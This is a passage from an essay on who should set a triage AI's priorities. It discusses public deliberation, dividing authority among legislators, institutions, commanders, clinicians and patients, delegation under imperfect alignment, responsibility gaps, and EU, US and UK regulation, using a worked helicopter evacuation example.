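The same public can also appear to hold different views depending on the question. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues deliberately asked about AI without mentioning a human alternative, and they acknowledge that this may have produced more favorable answers. Rolison and colleagues asked people to compare humans and AI directly and found a slight preference for humans, which disappeared once the program performed better. The two studies concerned different kinds of care, so wording may not explain the whole difference.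 Still, an official who wanted public approval for an AI could choose the question more likely to produce it.

Questions about priorities have the same weakness. "Should an innocent bystander go before the man who attacked her?" sounds easy to answer. In the helicopter example, the same rule can also be described by asking "Should five more people die in every hundred incidents so that attackers go last?", and people might answer that very differently. Public support for a rule is a weak mandate if it depends on which question people heard.

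Public deliberation is a possible remedy. Organizers bring a group together, explain the medical facts, and let participants question experts and one another before they decide. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues say their own survey probably recorded intuitive responses rather than considered opinions. A deliberating group could hear both questions about the attacker, learn how many people would die under each rule, and listen to a disabled person or a former prisoner before choosing. An answer that stayed the same under both wordings would be better evidence of what people want.

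Deliberation has weaknesses of its own. The organizers choose the experts and the options, people with little free time are less likely to attend, and a confident speaker can sway a small group. Twenty or thirty participants also can't represent every minority. Organizers should therefore publish the materials and record the reasons of those who disagreed. They could also put the same question to a second group to see whether the result depended on who took part.

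The public may need to approve the numbers a system uses to rank people, as well as the principles behind them. In early 2021, for example, the German state of Bavaria used software to assign vaccine appointments to people aged 80 or over and to younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. According to Lünich and Kieslich, the software prioritized people by age but assigned each younger person a random value between 80 and 100. An 80-year-old had a value of 80, so nearly every younger person ranked higher. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them manually. Someone who had approved making both groups eligible would not have known that the software ranked 80-year-olds last. A public body that sets a triage profile should therefore see how the finished system ranks sample casualties before approving it.

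## Dividing the authority and assigning responsibility

Clinicians, institutions, commanders and patients each have a good claim to part of an AI's decision profile and a weak claim to the rest. One option is to divide the profile among them, within limits fixed by law:

| Party | What it decides | In the helicopter example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature or treaty states | Which attributes may never count | Unit membership, blame and quality of life have no weight |
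| Accountable institution, such as an army's medical service | Published values, or ranges of values, for everything else | Rank by survival gain, with a lottery if the top gains are within ten percentage points |
| Military command | Resources and eligibility | One seat, open to all three casualties |
| Clinician | Adjustments within a published range, and overrides | Corrects a survival estimate |
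| Patient | Whether to refuse | Declines the seat |

In war, the Geneva rules already exclude unit membership and blame as triage criteria. For a civilian disaster, a legislature would have to decide whether blame may count, and an ambulance control room would take the place of military command.

Published work supports parts of this arrangement. Cohn and colleagues would let medics keep personal profiles within limits set by doctrine or ethical standards. The ATRACT researchers want casualty priority rules that no order can override, and want qualified staff to keep authority over triage. The Institute of Medicine recommended that state health departments write crisis standards after consulting the public, and that clinicians apply them. McDougall defends using patients' values, but only in their own treatment. None of them argues for the whole arrangement, and Gross would probably object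 to ruling out unit membership.

### One seat and five parties

The law excludes unit membership and blame, which leaves only the survival gains: 0.30 for the soldier, 0.50 for the attacker and 0.45 for the bystander. Under the institution's rule, the attacker and the bystander enter a lottery, which gives an average of 1.325 expected survivors. Always choosing the attacker would give 1.35, so the lottery leads to two or three more deaths per hundred incidents. The institution would have to defend those deaths in public.

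The commander can change the result without changing any values, for example by reporting that a second helicopter with room for everyone left behind will arrive within the hour.

| Casualty | Survival with the first seat | Survival if waiting for the second helicopter | Gain from the first seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Attacker | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Bystander | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

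The bystander now gets the first seat without a lottery. If the medic then finds that the attacker's tourniquet has slipped and lowers his estimated chance of surviving the wait to 0.10, the attacker's gain rises to 0.60 and he goes instead. If the attacker is awake and refuses, the seat returns to the bystander.

The clinician's range is the hardest part to justify. Suppose each medic could set the lottery margin anywhere between two and ten percentage points. In the original example, the attacker would always get the seat at a margin of two and would get it half the time at ten. His chances would again depend on who was on duty, which is the unequal treatment that a shared profile was meant to prevent. The institution should therefore publish a single value for anything that ranks casualties. Ranges make more sense for matters such as how much danger a medic will accept to reach a casualty,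 because she is risking her own life.

### Delay, gaps and shifted blame

The legal limits, the published values and most eligibility rules are set before an emergency, so the five parties don't need to confer while casualties wait for evacuation. Delay is a more serious problem when a rule is wrong and several parties have to agree on a correction. Giving one official the power to suspend an attribute immediately, but not to add one, would reduce the harm until they agree.

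Dividing the profile also leaves gaps that nobody is assigned to fill. Suppose a helicopter has room for either one casualty on a stretcher or two who can sit. The stretcher patient would gain 0.50 from evacuation, and the other two would gain 0.30 each. Ranking people individually would send the stretcher patient, while maximizing the total gain would send the other two. Command decided how much space there was, and the institution decided how to rank individuals, but neither chose between these methods, so an engineer or the model's default profile would. The institution can test for such gaps and tell the AI to pass unfamiliar cases to the medic, but it won't foresee every gap.

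Dividing authority over the profile also makes it easier to shift blame. After a death, the medic can say she followed the AI, the developer can say it applied the institution's target, the institution can say it obeyed the law, and the commander can say he only counted seats. All four statements could be true. The arrangement therefore needs a record of who set each value, who supplied each fact, and who approved what.

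### Four hard cases

Suppose communications fail just after the message about the second helicopter. The AI still has the legal limits and the institution's values, but its information about transport is getting older. If it keeps counting on the second helicopter, it sends the bystander, and if it stops, it holds a lottery between her and the attacker. The institution has to decide in advance how long such a message remains valid. Losing contact should never relax a limit, because otherwise an enemy could change the AI's priorities by jamming the radio.

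Allied forces may also bring different rules to the same incident. One ally's AI might rank casualties by survival gain while another's puts whoever is worst off first. The allies can combine their limits by leaving out every attribute that either of them excludes, unless one country's law requires an attribute that the other's forbids. Combining their values is harder, because averaging can fail, as it did for the day and night medics. They could agree that the force operating a helicopter applies its own profile to the seats. That rule is simple, but it lets the country with the most helicopters set priorities for everyone's wounded.

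A medic who thinks the AI has misjudged a wound should override it without asking anyone, but if she overrides it because she thinks attackers deserve to wait, she brings back a preference that the law excluded. She could also describe that moral reason as a medical one. A single incident would rarely reveal this, but a review of many might. For example, if medics override 5% of the AI's choices overall but 40% of those that favor an attacker, blame is probably influencing their decisions.

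When one medic hands over to another during an incident, the shared profile stays the same, so nobody loses a place because the new medic has different views about blame. The new medic needs a record of refusals, corrected estimates and lottery results. The lottery results have to stand. If she could redraw once when she disliked the winner, a casualty she favored would have a 75% chance of getting the seat instead of 50%. With unlimited redraws, that casualty would be almost certain to get it. Her tolerance for danger may still differ from her predecessor's, which could change whom she reaches first.

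### Reserving decisions for people

The parties also have to settle which decisions the AI makes alone. To study this question, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to sort simulated patients in a pandemic. Each patient could go to intensive care, to a ward or home, and there were too few beds. The participants worked with an AI in three ways:

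- Decision support: the AI gives advice and the person makes every decision.
- Dynamic task allocation: the AI handles ordinary cases and passes morally difficult ones to the person, who can change the division of work.
- Supervised autonomy: the AI makes every decision, using values it collected from the person beforehand. The person watches and can correct those values only for the next round.

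The researchers intend supervised autonomy for work that is too fast for people or done where communications are unreliable, so it most closely matches the situation of a medic cut off from command.

Dynamic task allocation is a practical way to reserve decisions for people, because the AI only has to recognize a moral choice, not resolve it. In the experiment, the AI referred the decision to the person when two patients had equal scores and only one bed was left. That rule would miss the choice over the helicopter seat. The attacker scores 0.50 and the bystander 0.45, so the AI would send the attacker without asking. With a margin of 0.10 for treating scores as equal, the AI would refer this choice to a person. Whoever sets that margin controls which choices people see, so the institution should publish it too.

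The scoring in the experiment also shows why legal limits have to come first. The AI gave patients 3, 2 or 1 points for severe, average or mild symptoms, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each preference the participant had stated about age, profession, gender and family situation. Intensive care required 2.5 points. If a participant favored women and people under 60 and had no other preferences, a 40-year-old woman with average symptoms would score 2.5 and go to intensive care, while a 65-year-old man with the same symptoms would score 1.5 and go to a ward. This was a simple test system, but an institution could build the same thing if it asked its clinicians for their values without ruling out any of those values.

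Five of the seven participants ranked decision support first, mainly because they felt in complete control, and six liked supervised autonomy least. None felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control, and they did not feel responsible for decisions they only watched. These results are only suggestive because the study had seven participants and one simulated task. They point to a weakness in the layered arrangement, since a clinician who helped choose the settings last month may not feel responsible for today's decisions.

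The design they preferred also has a weakness. Many participants changed their decision when the AI's advice differed from it. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the judgments of ten people who weren't medical experts. Participants also rarely read the AI's explanations, because they felt short of time.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) discusses a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is control over what happens in practice. An AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if people still sign off on every decision. For example, a medic who approves the AI's first choice for forty casualties in a row may have only formal authority.

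### When imperfect alignment is good enough

No AI will match an approved profile exactly, so an institution needs to know how much error it can accept. Trusting an AI with every possible problem requires near-perfect agreement on values, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also shows that delegating a particular kind of problem can be reasonable with much less. The person deciding whether to delegate compares expected losses. In simplified form, the expected loss is

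L = Σ (probability of a case) × (value lost through mistakes in that case)

and delegation makes sense if *L* is no higher for the AI than for the person. Mistakes count according to how much they cost, and rare cases count for less than common ones.

Suppose an institution measures losses in expected survivors. Suppose also that its AI estimates injuries better than a tired medic does, but gives some weight to blame when the target weight is zero.

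| Type of incident | Incidents per hundred | Medic's loss per incident | AI's loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No casualty is to blame | 80 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One casualty is to blame | 20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Across a hundred incidents, letting the medic make every decision loses 6.0 expected survivors, and letting the AI make every decision loses 3.6. The best arrangement loses 2.8. It has the AI decide when nobody is to blame for the incident and the medic decide when somebody is, so it works only if one of them can tell the two types of incident apart.

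Whether an institution should delegate to the AI also depends on where it uses the AI. If more than half of incidents involved a casualty who was to blame, the AI would do worse than the medic overall. Good results after earthquakes are therefore a poor reason to delegate after bombings, where the casualties may include the bomber.

An AI may also have access to more resources than a medic. If it is connected to every helicopter in the region, it might find a second seat and save more people despite its flawed values, but it might also divert a helicopter from another incident where the need is greater. The framework accounts for this by comparing results across the different sets of problems that the person and the AI would each face.

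Lower expected loss can't justify breaking a legal limit. In the example, delegating everything saves more people than leaving everything to the medic, but it also treats attackers worse because they are blamed. An army bound by the Geneva rules can't accept that bias in return for better results elsewhere.

The framework has limits as a guide to triage. The formal results assume ideally rational decision-makers, and the method for comparing losses covers only choices to accept or reject a gamble. The framework also assumes a prior decision about whose values define a loss. A bystander and a medic who favors her own unit would calculate different losses from the same decisions. A setting authority can use the framework to decide when to delegate, but someone must first decide who that authority is.

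### Danaher on tragic choices

Many philosophers worry that AI will create responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no person is responsible for it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that some of these gaps are welcome when they involve tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. Triage is one of the paper's main examples. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other.

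Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can deny that it was tragic, hand it to somebody else, or accept responsibility and live with the guilt. Denial requires ignoring the truth, and accepting responsibility can lead to excessive blame and distress. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating to it could reduce the total burden, but only if people don't then blame whoever delegated.

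The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that a person who delegates loses no responsibility. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when they have a machine do it. Rubel and co-authors warn of "agency laundering", in which an organization uses software to hide its part in a harmful decision.

Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is terrible. For example, two farmers who disagree about a field can sensibly refer the dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, so delegating a genuinely tragic choice does not help anyone escape deserved blame. He accepts that some organizations will abuse this excuse, so he wants open deliberation before anyone delegates and suggests that social insurance could compensate people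 for serious unexpected harm.

His argument is persuasive in the medic's case. If the attacker loses a fair lottery and dies, nobody should blame the medic. But she is the person most likely to be blamed, because she is the human closest to the decision. Danaher cites Elish's term for this danger, a "moral crumple zone", where responsibility falls on users who had no say in a system's design. Health professionals who only supervised an AI in the triage experiment did not feel responsible for its decisions, but an angry family might still hold them responsible.

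The argument is much weaker for whoever sets the profile, because they have months to decide, can consult others, and don't yet know who the casualties will be. Adding 0.24 for members of one's own unit is an avoidable policy, even if every later choice between casualties is tragic. The comparison with the farmers also fails here, because a bystander never agreed to let the AI decide her case.

Danaher also suggests that an opaque system is sometimes better, because it spares people from seeing exactly how it traded one value against another. In triage, opacity would prevent a family from finding out whether their relative lost a fair lottery or was a victim of bias. A system can withhold the details from a medic during an incident without withholding them from everybody afterwards.

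Answering for a decision, in the sense of explaining and defending it, is different from being to blame for its result. With that distinction, much of Danaher's view is compatible with holding the setting authority to account:

| What happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The approved profile favored one side's soldiers | Whoever approved it |
| The software departed from the approved profile | The developer, and the institution that tested it |
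| A promised second helicopter did not exist | Command |
| A medic put the attacker last as a punishment | The medic |
| A casualty died after losing a fair lottery | The institution explains the rule, but nobody is to blame for the result |

The institution should also name one person who must be the first to reply to families, so that they don't have to work out which row applies. Compensation need not wait until the parties agree on who was at fault.

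### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triage patients in emergency care. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that prioritizes emergency-department patients as high-risk even if it performs no diagnosis. Triage software that counts as a medical device can also be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for products.

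A provider can't avoid this classification by having a person approve the AI's decisions, or by splitting the system into parts that look harmless on their own. Dividing authority over a triage AI would therefore not exempt it. The draft exempts a display that shows an on-site commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, as long as it doesn't evaluate the casualties for triage. Such a display can still affect priorities if it misses some of the wounded.

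Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main duties will take effect on December 2, 2027, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and on August 2, 2028, for those covered by the product rules. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation doesn't settle whether a new decision profile counts as a significant design change.

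The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one reason is that international law governs defense policy. The same recital applies the Act to a military system if someone uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes. An army that used its triage AI after an earthquake could therefore have to meet rules that did not apply on the battlefield. A contributor to Verfassungsblog also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which could matter for police medics after a terrorist attack.

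The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and organizations that use these systems must assign that oversight to competent people. It regulates how providers build and test a system and how organizations supervise it, but not whose priorities a triage system should follow.

### US device rules and defense policy

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify, because clinicians have too little time for that review. Most mass-casualty triage AI would therefore count as a device. An aid for soldiers without medical training wouldn't qualify in any case, because the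 exemption covers only software for health professionals.

The FDA reviews whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. A manufacturer can get advance approval for specified later changes, and could perhaps use this route to have a range of targets reviewed. The FDA would then know which targets the software could use, but it has no rule on who may choose among them.

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It covers weapons, so it doesn't govern a triage AI. The department's broader ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, hold personnel responsible for the development and use of AI, call for steps to reduce unintended bias, and require a way to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. In January 2026 the defense secretary ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which makes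 it harder for a developer to impose its own limits on a profile.

Britain's defense ministry published similar principles in 2022, including clear human responsibility for the outcomes of AI systems. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires defense organizations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. This comes closest to naming who sets the decision profile, because the officer is an identifiable person. But the officer oversees ethical risk and compliance across an organization's AI. The directive doesn't give that officer, the medical service or anyone else the specific right to decide how much blame, unit membership or survival gain should count in triage.
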